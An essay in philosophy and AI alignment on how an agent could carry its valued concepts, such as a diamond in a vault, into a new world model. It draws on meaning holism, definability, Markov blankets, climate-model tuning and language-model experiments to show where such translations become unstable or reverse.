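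The search could even reverse the evaluation. Suppose a translation replaces "wrong" with "not wrong" throughout Müller's argument. The premises become "everything the gardener does is wrong" and "killing a human being is never wrong", which still imply that the gardener has not killed the cook. This is a compensating translation like the one that reversed the diamond and the wiring. An agent that aimed to avoid wrong acts under this translation would no longer object to killing.

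The book chapter *Skeptical Repercussions* treats this kind of underdetermination in ethics as a problem about what we can know, not about what moral words mean. Defenders of the concept-by-concept proposal identify meaning with predictive content, so they cannot separate the two problems.

One way to avoid the problem is to put only descriptive concepts in the world model, such as how much someone suffers and whether anyone intended it, and have the utility function specify how bad each combination is. The agent would then have only descriptive concepts to translate. But someone would first have to describe cruelty without evaluative terms. Väyrynen's view suggests that this is possible in principle, while Müller doubts that anyone can separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept.

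Alternatively, the agent could require a translated concept to recommend the same choices as the old one in familiar cases. This would exclude the reversal of "wrong", since the old concept ruled out killing. Müller accepts that ethics aims mainly at evaluation and action, not prediction, so this is a natural requirement for an evaluative concept. But it goes beyond the concept-by-concept proposal, which requires a translation only to preserve predictions.

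## How much of the surrounding theory a translation needs

An agent uses its other value judgements to draw predictions from "bad", and a claim about wiring to draw them from "diamond in the vault". Even one such assumption defeats the proposal to translate concepts one at a time, but the remedy depends on how many there are. If the diamond concept depends only on the wiring claim, the agent can translate the two together and ignore the rest of its theory. A map between two models has 16 entries if each model has two yes-or-no variables, and about 4.2 million if each has eleven. If the diamond concept depends on the whole theory, the agent needs something like de Blanc's method, which is impractical for large models.

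Duhem thought dependence comes in degrees. He compared physics to an organism in which no part can work without all the others, even the most remote, "some more so than others, but all to some degree". He did not say how to measure the degree.

### From the whole of science to clusters

In 1991 Quine called his 1951 claim about the whole of science "needlessly strong". By then he preferred clusters with "critical semantic mass", meaning just enough sentences to imply an observable effect of an observable experimental condition. Most commentators conclude that he had given up an extreme view for a moderate one.

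Verhaegh thinks that only the emphasis changed, and separates three claims in Quine's early work:

- **Maximal inclusion:** every prediction involves the whole of science.
- **Universal revisability:** we could revise any statement in response to experience.
- **Maximal integration:** all the sciences form one system.

Quine kept the claim about integration, although he accepted that scientists can usually revise widely separate fields independently. He also still held that any statement can be revised. He later said that giving up a logical truth after a failed prediction is pointless, because our remaining beliefs still imply it, but we could change the underlying logic instead.

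In each passage that commentators cite as evidence that Quine changed his mind about maximal inclusion, he goes on to say that the strong claim is true or defensible in a "legalistic" way. As Verhaegh explains this, we could respond to a failed prediction by keeping every sentence in the cluster and changing our logic or the rules of our language, which all clusters share. Quine stopped stressing the claim because his case against a sharp line between truths of meaning and truths of fact requires only that every sentence can be revised and that each prediction requires some cluster of sentences.

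This is a convincing reading of Quine, but the legalistic claim is about what we could give up after a prediction fails, while a translation depends on what we need to derive the prediction. An agent that replaces its physics will normally keep its logic and the rules of probability, so it can think in terms of clusters when translating.

However, each of Quine's clusters contains only the claims needed for one prediction, while a concept's predictive content covers every test. The agent needs a claim about wiring to predict the picture, one about the scale to predict its reading, and one about glass to predict a scratch. Each cluster is small, but together they could include much of physics.

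### What compactness shows

Morrison reports Alan Weir's 1985 argument against holism about prediction. First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", is compact, which means that if a theory entails an observation, some finite part of the theory entails it too. This is because a proof has finitely many steps and so uses finitely many premises. If a theory contains infinitely many sentences, then no prediction can require all of them.

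Morrison's summary overstates the compactness theorem as the claim that every finite part of the theory entails the observation. The vault is a counterexample. Suppose the theory consists of D, W and the rule that links them to the picture. All three together entail S, but no single one or pair does. Compactness therefore does not show that single statements entail predictions.

A finite part can also be very large. Suppose the picture reaches the screen through 1,000 relays, and each faulty relay reverses it. To derive S from D, the agent needs to know about every relay, because any relay it leaves out might reverse the picture.

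In any case, a world model usually assigns probabilities, and compactness is about entailment. If each relay independently works with a probability of 0.999, the diamond raises the probability of the picture by

(2 × 0.999 − 1)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135,

compared with 0.998 for a single relay. Each relay is almost perfect, but the agent's opinions about all of them together determine most of what the diamond predicts. Weir also concluded, according to Morrison, that a holist should take "deriving a prediction" to mean something other than listing a theory's logical consequences.

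### Molecularism and where to draw the line

Molecularists tie a word's meaning to the meanings of a few others. They might say that "kill" depends on "cause" and "die", and Block, in *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, suggests that "chase" might mean "try to catch". Many different theories can share such a small group of links. Michael Dummett and Michael Devitt have both defended views of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of Dummett's worries about holism was that it would mean nobody could learn part of a language without first mastering all of it.

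The usual objection is that a molecularist has to say which links fix a word's meaning. We can infer from "bachelor" that someone is unmarried, and perhaps that he dislikes commitment, but only the link to "unmarried" seems to belong to the meaning. To justify treating the two links differently, a molecularist apparently needs the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact that Quine attacked. Fodor and Lepore argue that without it, anyone who counts some links has no good reason to exclude the rest.

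Block replies that this argument is fallacious. There is no principled number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Many philosophers have also become more hopeful about finding a workable version of the distinction, although the distinction remains controversial.

Block's reply shows that holism does not follow from the lack of a sharp line, but it does not identify which links matter, and there may be many of them. Block points out that physics students learn "force", "mass", "kinetic energy" and "momentum" together, by solving problems, because no definition explains any of them in terms the students already understand. The smallest unit that gives "mass" its meaning might therefore be most of mechanics.

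To recover the concept "diamond", an agent only has to know which other concepts it must translate, not which links fix the meaning of "diamond". If its model is formal, it can identify those concepts with tests that do not rely on a distinction between meaning and fact.

### When other terms define a concept

In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a theory's other terms do not define a given term. The method is to find two models of the theory, meaning two situations in which all its sentences are true, that agree on the other terms but differ on the given one. In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that if a first-order theory has no such pair of models, it implies an explicit definition of the term using the others.

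A vault with a diamond and normal wiring gives a picture of a diamond, and so does an empty vault with faulty wiring. These two situations agree on S and differ on D, so S alone does not define D. But no two situations agree on both S and W and differ on D, so by Beth's theorem S and W together must define D. The definition is that the diamond is in the vault exactly when S and W have the same truth value.

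The agent could therefore keep S, translate only W, and use this definition to recover D. If it reversed W by mistake, it would also reverse D. The test counts how many concepts the agent has to translate together but does not check whether the translations are correct.

A more serious limit is that a definition holds only relative to a theory. In Newtonian mechanics, a moving body's mass equals its momentum divided by its speed, and also twice its kinetic energy divided by the square of its speed, so either formula can define mass. In relativity the two formulas disagree. For a body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light, the first gives 1.25 times the rest mass and the second gives about 1.39 times. An agent that carried a definition of mass into its new theory would first have to choose between them, and the old theory gives no reason to prefer either.

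Definability is also all or nothing. Suppose the camera gets one picture in 100 wrong even when the wiring is normal. The diamond could then be present or absent with the same picture and the same wiring, so S and W no longer define D, although they still nearly determine it.

### When neighbouring variables screen off the rest

For probabilistic models, the corresponding idea is the Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A set of variables B is a Markov blanket for a concept C if, once we know B, the remaining variables R tell us nothing more about C:

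P(C | B, R) = P(C | B).

This resembles the mediation condition for natural latents, except that here the neighbours of a concept separate it from the rest of the model.

Many models are networks with arrows from causes to effects. In such a network, a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects always form a blanket. For the diamond, these are the picture and the wiring. The electrician's skill affects the wiring, but someone who knows the picture and the state of the wiring learns nothing more about the diamond from the electrician's record.

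A variable's blanket can be small even in a huge model. If each of a network's 10,000 variables has at most three direct causes and five direct effects, no blanket contains more than 3 + 5 + (5 × 2) = 18 variables.

A translation can be large even when the blanket is small, because the variables in the blanket may be hidden too. The agent can't see the wiring, so it has to translate the concept of wiring as well, and the blanket of the wiring includes the electrician's skill. The blanket of the electrician's skill includes the wiring in every other building where the electrician has worked. To find everything that can matter, we start from the diamond and move from neighbour to neighbour, stopping whenever we reach something the agent observes. Once the agent has all its observations, it can learn nothing more about the diamond from the hidden variables outside this region.

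An extra observation can make the region much smaller. If the agent can inspect the wiring directly, the search stops at the wiring, and the diamond is the only hidden variable left. Whether a concept is local therefore depends partly on the agent's instruments.

How much of the surrounding theory a translation needs also depends on the variables we use to describe the model. Suppose we replace "the diamond is in the vault" with "the diamond is in the vault exactly when it is raining". As long as the model also has a variable for rain, it can make all the same predictions, but the new variable has rain in its blanket. A person who builds a network chooses sensible variables, but a neural network that learns its own model does not come with a labelled list of them.

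### Climate models as a hard case

Climate models do come with labelled parts. They simulate the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice, and use sub-models called parameterizations for processes too small to represent directly, such as the formation of clouds. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg nevertheless argued in 2010 that scientists cannot tell how much each part contributes to a model's successes and failures. O’Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, sets out their reasons:

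- The parts affect one another throughout a simulation, so the result is more than a combination of separate results.
- Programmers add quick fixes, or "kludges", that suit the model as it is at the time.
- Later parts come to depend on earlier ones, including the fixes, which makes the earlier ones hard to change.

Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, adds that modellers tune the parts to one another. For example, they may set the number that controls how much moisture the air takes up to a value that makes the whole model match observed cloud cover or rainfall. They take all the other settings as given, including the wrong ones, so an error in one part can offset an error in another. A cloud parameterization typically has more than two dozen such numbers, and most have no clear physical meaning.

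A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose that clouds really change the Earth's energy balance by −2 units and airborne particles by −1, but a tuned model has these the wrong way round:

| Cloud part | Particle part | Total (the observed value is −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned: −1 | Tuned: −2 | −3 |
| Correct: −2 | Tuned: −2 | −4 |
| Tuned: −1 | Correct: −1 | −2 |
| Correct: −2 | Correct: −1 | −3 |

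Correcting either part alone makes the total worse. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell the tuned model from the correct one, just as someone watching the vault's camera cannot detect that both the diamond and the wiring have been reversed. An agent that valued what this model represents as the effect of clouds would partly value a correction for an error about particles.

Lenhard and Winsberg take their evidence from projects that compare models. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began in 1989, 31 groups ran their models with the same sea temperatures. The organisers hoped to trace strengths and weaknesses to particular parts of the models, but conceded in their review that some errors remained unexplained. Lenhard and Winsberg add that plans for a later project nearly dropped this aim, and that another project, which simulated a planet covered in water,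 postponed it.

O'Loughlin answers that these failures may have more to do with the comparisons than with the models. The models differed in many unsystematic ways, and knowledge of how each one worked stayed mostly with the people who built it. Scientists have also traced many errors successfully:

- In the same 1989 project, a study of 15 models found that some of them implied that ocean heat flowed the wrong way in parts of the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, the heat flowed the right way.
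- Scientists at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research found that their model became too warm when they gave it new data on emissions. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations and found that the parts that produce clouds were the main cause.
- A comparison of only four models traced a difference in their forecasts of ozone to one model's lack of certain chemical reactions on the surfaces of particles.

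Clouds also explain much of a more recent disagreement. RealClimate (2020) describes a group of new models whose climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was much higher than the accepted range of roughly 2 to 4.5°C. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022) notes that it is hard to work out why such models give these values, and connects the difficulty with Lenhard and Winsberg's argument. Mark Zelinka and colleagues nevertheless attributed a large part of the high values to clouds over the Southern Ocean.

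These cases show that it is sometimes possible to trace an error to a part, and Lenhard now says holism "comes in degrees". But replacing a part reveals its effect only within one model. In the example above, the same correction to the clouds makes the total worse if the particle part is tuned and better if it is correct. The test with observed cloud effects is more persuasive than most, because the replacement came from outside the models and nobody had tuned it to fit them.

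O'Loughlin also objects that Lenhard and Winsberg never make clear what it would take to know the "extent" of a part's contribution. A holist could answer any successful diagnosis by saying that the clouds were responsible only in combination with everything else. If no result could count against the holist's claim, citing the record of model comparisons in its favour would be pointless.

A related dispute is about errors in the computation. Winsberg argues that in practice modellers cannot test their assumptions about the world separately from the approximations they use to solve the equations on a computer. In *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, Jebeile and Ardourel treat this as a new form of Duhem's problem.

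### Measuring how local a concept is

For any given model, we can define the extent of a concept's dependence by an experiment. Let C be the valued concept, and write its predictive content for each test t as

Δ(t) = P(t | C) − P(t | not C).

To measure how much of the surrounding theory a concept C needs, we hold fixed a set K of other parts of the model, including the agent's opinions as well as the model's laws. We then vary everything else over a range of alternatives and record the largest change in Δ(t) across all tests. If this change is smaller than some tolerance, then C depends, to that accuracy, on nothing outside K. The smallest K that meets this condition is what C needs.

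In the vault with one camera, the diamond raises the probability of the picture by 2w − 1, where w is the probability of normal wiring. If w can be anything from 0.9 to 0.99, the increase ranges from 0.8 to 0.98, a spread of 0.18. This is within a tolerance of 0.2, so K can be empty, and the diamond has predictive content that does not depend on the exact probability the agent gives to normal wiring. If the tolerance is 0.1, the spread is too large and K has to include the wiring.

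We have to vary the parts together as well as separately. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a "first law of climate modeling", which was to make no more than one change to a model at a time. This helps us find the cause of a particular change, but we can miss how much a concept depends on many parts at once. Suppose the 1,000 relays between the camera and the screen are all perfect. If we lower the reliability of one of them to 0.999, the difference the diamond makes falls only from 1 to 0.998, so testing the relays one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. If we lower all of them to 0.999, the difference falls to 0.135.

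Trying every combination is rarely possible. With an old and a new version of each of 20 parts, there are about a million combinations, far more than the 300 or so runs in the study of the overheated model. Experimenters would have to test a sample, so they could miss a combination that matters.

The result also depends on which alternatives we allow. If we include every change that logic permits, and even changes to logic itself, K will contain almost the whole theory, and in that sense Quine's early claim is legalistically true. If we include only alternatives the agent takes seriously, K may be small.

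An agent that already has its new model can narrow the range further, because it only has to consider the parts on which the two models differ. It can put the new versions of those parts into the old model, separately and in combination, and see whether its predictions about the diamond change. If they hardly change, it can keep its concept of a diamond and leave the rest of the theory untranslated. Climate modellers can run this kind of test because a new cloud parameterization has the same input and output variables as the one it replaces. A quantum model may have no parts that match those of the classical model it replaces, in which case the agent would have to translate some of the surrounding theory before it could run the test.

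## Whether dependence on the whole makes a translation unstable

Suppose an agent finds that its concept of a diamond depends on nearly all of its theory. This would be tolerable if small changes to the theory left the concept alone or changed it only slightly. Critics of holism argue that the holist cannot guarantee this, because if a concept's content depends on every belief, then every new belief changes every concept, including the ones in the utility function. On this view, even learning the price of tea would slightly change what the agent wants.

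### The instability objection

Jackman (1999), in *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, describes the supposed consequence that any change in our attitude toward a sentence changes the meanings of its terms and the contents of the beliefs we express with them. Suppose Peter believes that elephants are afraid of mice and Mary does not. On this view, they have different concepts, like Joan and John with their mushrooms. They do not really disagree about mice, because there is no single claim that Peter accepts and Mary rejects, and they do not really agree when both say that elephants are big. If Mary later seems to come round to Peter's view, she has only changed what she means by "elephant".

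The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even reasoning becomes a problem, because anyone who draws a new conclusion acquires a new belief, which changes the meanings of the terms in the premises, so the inference is no longer valid. An agent that worked out how to protect its diamond would have a slightly different goal by the time it finished. It would also have to translate its utility function after every observation, not only when it replaced its world model.

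### A function of everything need not be sensitive to everything

Jackman replies that holism does not imply instability. A student's final letter grade depends on every exam, quiz and piece of homework, but one more point on a quiz usually leaves the grade unchanged. The quiz still counts, because enough small changes together can change the grade. Similarly, the content of a concept could depend on all our beliefs even if different sets of beliefs could give it the same content. Jackman calls this view moderate holism, as opposed to radical holism, which holds that every difference in belief makes a difference in meaning.

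Jackman's main example is a principle of charity proposed by N. L. Wilson, on which a speaker's words refer to whatever makes the most of the speaker's beliefs true, with central beliefs counting for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* illustrate it with someone who believes that their favourite mug is in the kitchen and then decides that it is in the study. Mugs are still the objects that make most of this person's beliefs about mugs true. Similarly, a person who calls salamanders "lizards" does not mean "lizard or salamander", because that reading would make false their more central beliefs that all lizards are reptiles and that they use the word as zoologists do.

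Something similar happens in ontologies, the formal vocabularies used in computer science. In *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies*, Barton, Fabry and Ethier (2024) could check exactly how far a change spreads. They first define a term's meaning as all the necessary and sufficient conditions for it that follow from the ontology's defining statements. If "koalas are animals" is added to an ontology containing "squirrels are animals", no new condition on squirrels follows, so the meaning of "squirrel" stays the same. Adding "black squirrels are squirrels" does change it, because being a black squirrel is now sufficient for being a squirrel. Barton and colleagues then propose counting only necessary conditions, which removes this effect. But a new condition on vertebrates still changes the meaning of "vertebrate with a heart". They advise people who share an ontology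 to introduce a new term instead of altering one that others already use.

### Whether exact predictions can be stable

Jackman's reply is hard to use for the concept-by-concept proposal, because the proposal identifies content with predictions. Jackman concedes that a theory which identifies a concept's content with its role in inference may be unable to avoid instability, since the function from beliefs to content is then the identity function. An account based on charity avoids this because it takes the content of "elephant" to be elephants, which do not change when someone's beliefs about them do.

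In the vault, the diamond's presence changes the probability of seeing a diamond on the screen by 2w − 1, where w is the probability of normal wiring, so every change in w changes this difference. Even opinions that have nothing to do with the vault can matter, because a test can be a sequence of observations. Let r be the probability that a window will show rain, whether or not the diamond is in the vault. The probability of seeing a diamond on the screen and then rain at the window is wr if the diamond is in the vault and (1 − w)r if it is not, a difference of (2w − 1)r. With w at 0.9, a weather forecast that raises r from 0.3 to 0.5 raises this difference from 0.24 to 0.40.

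This function is not strictly one-to-one either. If the picture passes through two relays that work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, swapping the two probabilities leaves the predictions about the picture unchanged. But such coincidences do little to help an agent, which needs most changes of belief to leave its goal unchanged.

One could count only some of the predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bilgrami holds that only the beliefs relevant in a context fix what a word means there. When someone offers us sugar for our coffee, only our belief that sugar is sweet matters. An agent deciding whether to lock the vault could likewise ignore the weather. But it would have to consider the wiring when deciding whether to let an electrician in, and its utility function has to rank the results of both decisions.

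Robert Brandom bases content on the inferences we *should* make, not the ones we do make. For the vault, this would mean using the wiring's actual condition instead of the agent's opinion of it. The content of D would then stay the same whenever the agent changed its mind about the wiring, but the agent might not know what that content was. The content would also change if a thief reversed the wiring, even though the stone would be the same. The encyclopedia gives a parallel case. A rise in the price of gold can make it wrong to infer that gold is worth less than platinum, but it should not change the meaning of "gold".

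A more promising answer is that the agent searches the new model for the condition whose predictions are *closest* to the old ones, and doesn't need an exact match. A range of values of w can lead to the same condition, so this is a many-to-one function of the kind Jackman describes. It requires a measure of closeness, and it has boundaries, as letter grades do.

### Similar concepts in place of identical ones

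Many holists accept that contents keep changing but reply that they stay similar. If w falls from 0.90 to 0.89, the difference the diamond makes to the picture falls from 0.80 to 0.78, and it seems fussy to call the result a new concept.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, attack a version of this reply by the philosopher Paul Churchland, who treats concepts as positions in a space whose dimensions are properties. They object that we can compare two positions only if their spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose you think Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a dimension that mine lacks, and the geometry doesn't determine how much this matters. People can also share dimensions but weigh them differently, as when one person thinks being well read matters for philosophers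 but not for engineers, and another thinks the reverse.

The predictive proposal partly solves this problem. Its dimensions are tests, and an agent that keeps its sensors and actions has the same tests before and after it changes its model. The problem returns when the agent acquires a new instrument, for which the old model made no predictions. Even without a new instrument, the agent still has to decide how much each test counts, such as whether a disagreement about the picture matters as much as one about the weight.

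Churchland's own answer was to compare relative distances. Even if two neural networks have different numbers of units, we can check whether states that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Goldstone and Rogosky's program and the later work on text embeddings rely on the same idea. Fodor and Lepore reply that this compares brain states and not contents. They also imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them has an extra dimension for how alive things are, and places rocks above turtles on it. Their concepts of a rock match on every dimension they share, but are hardly the same concept.

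This is a good objection to comparing only the shared dimensions. It is weaker against comparing all the distances, because the second person's rocks would lie closer to animals than the first person's do, and the comparison would show this. Choosing which comparison to make is harder. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes research on neural activity as "hopelessly replete with competing methods" for measuring similarity. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that one popular method, which compares patterns of distances, can mislead researchers about whether two systems work in the same way.

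Fodor and Lepore also object that much of the point of thinking is to respond differently to situations that are nearly alike. A zircon is similar to a diamond, but people value diamonds more. A landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one, but the tiger makes it dangerous. This matters for values because an agent with a concept similar to its old one may still pursue something it would once have thought worthless.

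Small changes can also add up. If w falls from 0.9 to 0.1 in eighty steps of 0.01, each step changes the difference the diamond makes by only 0.02. Each version of the concept is very similar to the one before it, yet the last predicts the opposite of the first. An agent that checked each translation only against the previous one would see nothing wrong. Ordinary words have changed this way. "Awful", for example, once meant something like "awe-inspiring".

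### An experiment with two language models

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, tested how much concepts change in practice when a system that defines them by their relations learns something new. They used language models, which are holistic by construction because their representation of a word depends on its relations to the other words in the text.

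Grindrod and colleagues distinguish absolute instability, a change in a word's position in the space, from differential instability, a change in its distances from other words relative to one another. Rotating the whole space would change the words' coordinates but not the distances between them. They think only differential instability could interfere with communication, and they look for it in lists of each word's nearest neighbours.

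Their first model used Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but only 5,317 different ones. For each word, they counted how often every other word appeared within ten places on either side. They treated each word's counts as the coordinates of a vector and measured the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for words with the same pattern of neighbours. They then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words, and repeated the calculation.

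For the second, larger model, they trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, on 372,194 Wikipedia articles with about 143 million words. They trained it again after adding the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which increased the text by about 15 per cent.

| Word | Text added | Nearest neighbours that stayed on the list |
|---|---|---|
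| glass | Hemingway's story | 0 of 9 |
| know | Hemingway's story | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| atomism | Philosophy encyclopedia | 7 of 10 |
| can | Philosophy encyclopedia | 10 of 10, with the last two exchanged |

Stein uses "glass" twice, and its closest neighbours in the novel were "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade". After Hemingway's story was added, which is set in a café and uses the word five times, its closest neighbours were "saucer", "waiter" and "table". "Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and three times in Hemingway. The similarity of "know" to every other word changed, but only slightly. Its similarity to "understand" went from 0.95231 to 0.95284. "Atomism" appeared nine times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia.

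Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word is stable roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They add that larger models should be more stable even for rare words, because a rare word can move only relative to common words that have already settled. They regard the remaining instability as useful, since we want a model to reflect it when "glass" acquires a new use.

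The experiment is good evidence against the claim that any change in a holistic system changes everything to an important degree. It is weaker evidence about how stability varies from word to word, because the paper reports results for only four words. Word2vec also starts from random settings, so two runs on the same text differ. Without a repeated run, we cannot tell how much of the change in "atomism" came from the encyclopedia and how much from chance.

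An agent also needs more than a stable list of neighbouring words. In both versions of the larger model, the second closest word to "can" was "must", with a similarity of about 0.89, but a rule about what an agent can do is quite different from a rule about what it must do. Adding text to a corpus also resembles learning more within a theory rather than replacing classical physics with quantum physics.

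A critic could also ask how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues answer that success may come in degrees, and that we speak of failure only when we notice one. In their example, you ask whether I like peas, I say yes, and you serve marrowfat peas, which I dislike. We can correct the misunderstanding at the next dinner, but an agent that learned only by acting on its new concept that it was not similar enough might already have sold the diamond.

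### Distances that jump

Computer scientists face a version of the instability problem when deciding whether two states of a model are equivalent. Roughly, two states are *bisimilar* if they look the same and have the same probabilities of leading to bisimilar states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012) points out that this exact equivalence is unstable, because a slight change in the model's numbers can completely change which states are equivalent. The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no question with a distance between states, much as the similarity reply replaces sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

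But the distance can be unstable too. For example, two vaults might each display a diamond. In one, the diamond can never leave. In the other, a thief takes it each day with probability ε. If ε is zero, the vaults are bisimilar and the distance between them is zero. If ε is even slightly above zero, the diamond will almost certainly disappear from the second vault eventually, so a distance that gives full weight to differences however late they appear jumps from 0 to 1. Giving less weight to later differences removes the jump, because when ε is 0.0001 the chance of a theft within a hundred days is only about 1 per cent.

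*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (2025) identifies pairs of states that stay close together under any small change in the model's probabilities. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) explains that when people estimate these probabilities from data, merging two states that seem equivalent may be dangerous if a tiny error in the estimates hides a large distance between them. An agent that translates a concept faces the same danger, because a translation that matches perfectly at the current values of its beliefs could match very badly at slightly different values.

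### When the best match jumps

Predictive content can vary smoothly while the best translation changes abruptly. Suppose the agent's new model has a variable Z that is either 0 or 1. The agent learned the model from data, so Z has no label to show what it stands for. Under the new model, the picture of a diamond has probability 0.9 if Z = 1 and 0.1 if Z = 0.

The agent must match D with one value of Z and "not D" with the other. It adds up the absolute differences between the old and new predictions and chooses the match with the smaller total. The old model's figures are w with the diamond and 1 − w without it, so the costs are:

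- D matched with Z = 1: |w − 0.9| + |(1 − w) − 0.1| = 2|w − 0.9|
- D matched with Z = 0: |w − 0.1| + |(1 − w) − 0.9| = 2|w − 0.1|

| Probability of normal wiring (w) | Difference the diamond makes | Cost of Z = 1 | Cost of Z = 0 | What the agent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.80 | 0 | 1.60 | Z = 1 |
| 0.51 | +0.02 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Z = 1 |
| 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Z = 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | 1.60 | 0 | Z = 0 |

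For most values of w, this is the stability Jackman describes. The agent's confidence in the wiring can fall from 0.9 to 0.51 without changing what it values. But between 0.51 and 0.49 its goal reverses. That shift requires only a piece of evidence that is about 8 per cent more probable if the wiring is faulty than if it is normal, such as a slightly flickering light.

The similarity reply does not help here. The old concept at 0.51 is extremely similar to the old concept at 0.49, but the new model has only two candidates for translating it, and they are opposites.

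### Translating into a mixture

The agent could avoid a sharp choice by using a probabilistic map. Suppose it translates D as Z = 1 with probability p and as Z = 0 with probability 1 − p, and translates "not D" the other way round. D then predicts the picture with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which equals w if

p = (w − 0.1) / 0.8.

For any w between 0.1 and 0.9, this exactly reproduces the old predictions about the picture. If D had a prior probability of one half and a utility of 1, then Z = 1 now has a utility of p and Z = 0 has a utility of 1 − p.

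| Probability of normal wiring (w) | Utility of Z = 1 | Utility of Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | 0.5125 | 0.4875 |
| 0.49 | 0.4875 | 0.5125 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The mixture stops the utilities from jumping, but it also weakens the agent's goal. At w = 0.51 the two outcomes differ by only 0.025, so almost any other goal would outweigh the diamond. The agent's choices can still jump. If nothing else affects its utility, an agent that maximises utility will work for Z = 1 at 0.51 and for Z = 0 at 0.49. The mixture prevents its behaviour from suddenly reversing only if acting itself lowers utility. If acting lowered it by 0.05, for instance, the agent would leave things as they are while w was between 0.48 and 0.52.

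A person in this position would treat p as the probability that Z = 1 corresponds to the diamond, and would check the wiring before doing anything drastic. That is sensible if there is a fact about which value of Z corresponds to the diamond. Defenders of the concept-by-concept proposal cannot easily claim there is such a fact, because on their view the concept consists only of its predictions, and the mixture already reproduces them.

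The direction of the map also matters. De Blanc's map runs the other way, from each *new* state to a mixture of *old* ones. At w = 0.51, any mixture of D and "not D" gives the picture a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. D alone comes closest to 0.9 at that value of w, and "not D" alone comes closest at w = 0.49. So a map fitted to the picture in this direction jumps just as the best match does, even though it allows mixtures.

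### Adding a second sensor

A second source of evidence about the diamond, such as a scale under it, does better. Suppose the scale behaves the same way in both models, reading "heavy" with probability 0.95 if D is true in the old model or Z = 1 in the new one, and with probability 0.05 otherwise. Matching D with Z = 1 adds nothing to the total difference between the models' predictions, whereas matching it with Z = 0 adds |0.95 − 0.05| + |0.05 − 0.95| = 1.8.

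| Probability of normal wiring (w) | Total cost of Z = 1 | Total cost of Z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3.40 |
| 0.51 | 0.78 | 2.62 |
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 2.58 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The picture alone can favour Z = 0 by at most 1.6, so no value of w now reverses the choice. Even an agent that is certain the wiring is faulty still values Z = 1. The mixture also becomes sharp, since the best value of p is 1 for every w when the agent fits the picture and the scale together by the same measure.

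The scale must be accurate enough for its evidence to outweigh the camera's. If it were right only 85 per cent of the time in both models, the wrong match would add a penalty of 1.4, and the choice would still reverse when w fell below 0.15. With a weak second sensor, the boundary still exists but is farther from the agent's likely opinions.

More instruments make the match harder to overturn. Suppose the agent has ten, each of which it trusts with probability 0.9, and the new model gives them the same reliability. If the agent's trust in one falls to 0.1, the comparison hardly changes. Its trust in six would have to fall that far before it preferred the wrong match. Natural latents require this redundancy, which makes the best match depend little on any one instrument, just as a grade based on many pieces of homework depends little on any one of them.

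The philosopher Eric Lormand once defended holism on similar grounds. He proposed that a concept has many meanings, each a rough, separate test for using it. A child might call something a bird if it is a feathered flying animal, if Mommy calls it "a bird", or if it is similar enough to certain known birds. If one test changes, the others remain, and a blind brother who has only Mommy's test can still agree with the child about some birds.

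In *Multiple Meanings and the Stability of Content*, Margolis and Laurence (1998) reply that a holist cannot keep the tests separate. A new belief about feathers changes the meaning of "feather" and therefore of "bird". Since birds are animals, the meaning of "animal" also changes, then those of "human" and "mommy", which changes the test that depended on what Mommy says. They conclude that any stability comes from the part of the theory that is not holistic.

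In the vault, part of that stability comes from the observations, which both models describe in the same way. The rest comes from assuming that the agent's opinion of the scale stays fixed while its opinion of the wiring changes. Let v be the probability of a correct reading from the scale under the old model, with the new model as before. As long as w is between 0.1 and 0.9 and v is between 0.05 and 0.95, the agent matches D with Z = 1 if w + v is more than 1, and with Z = 0 if it is less. When v is 0.95, doubts about the wiring cannot bring the total below 1, because w is at least 0.1. But if the agent starts to suspect that one saboteur has tampered with both instruments, w and v can fall together from 0.51 to 0.49, and the goal reverses as suddenly as it did with the camera alone.
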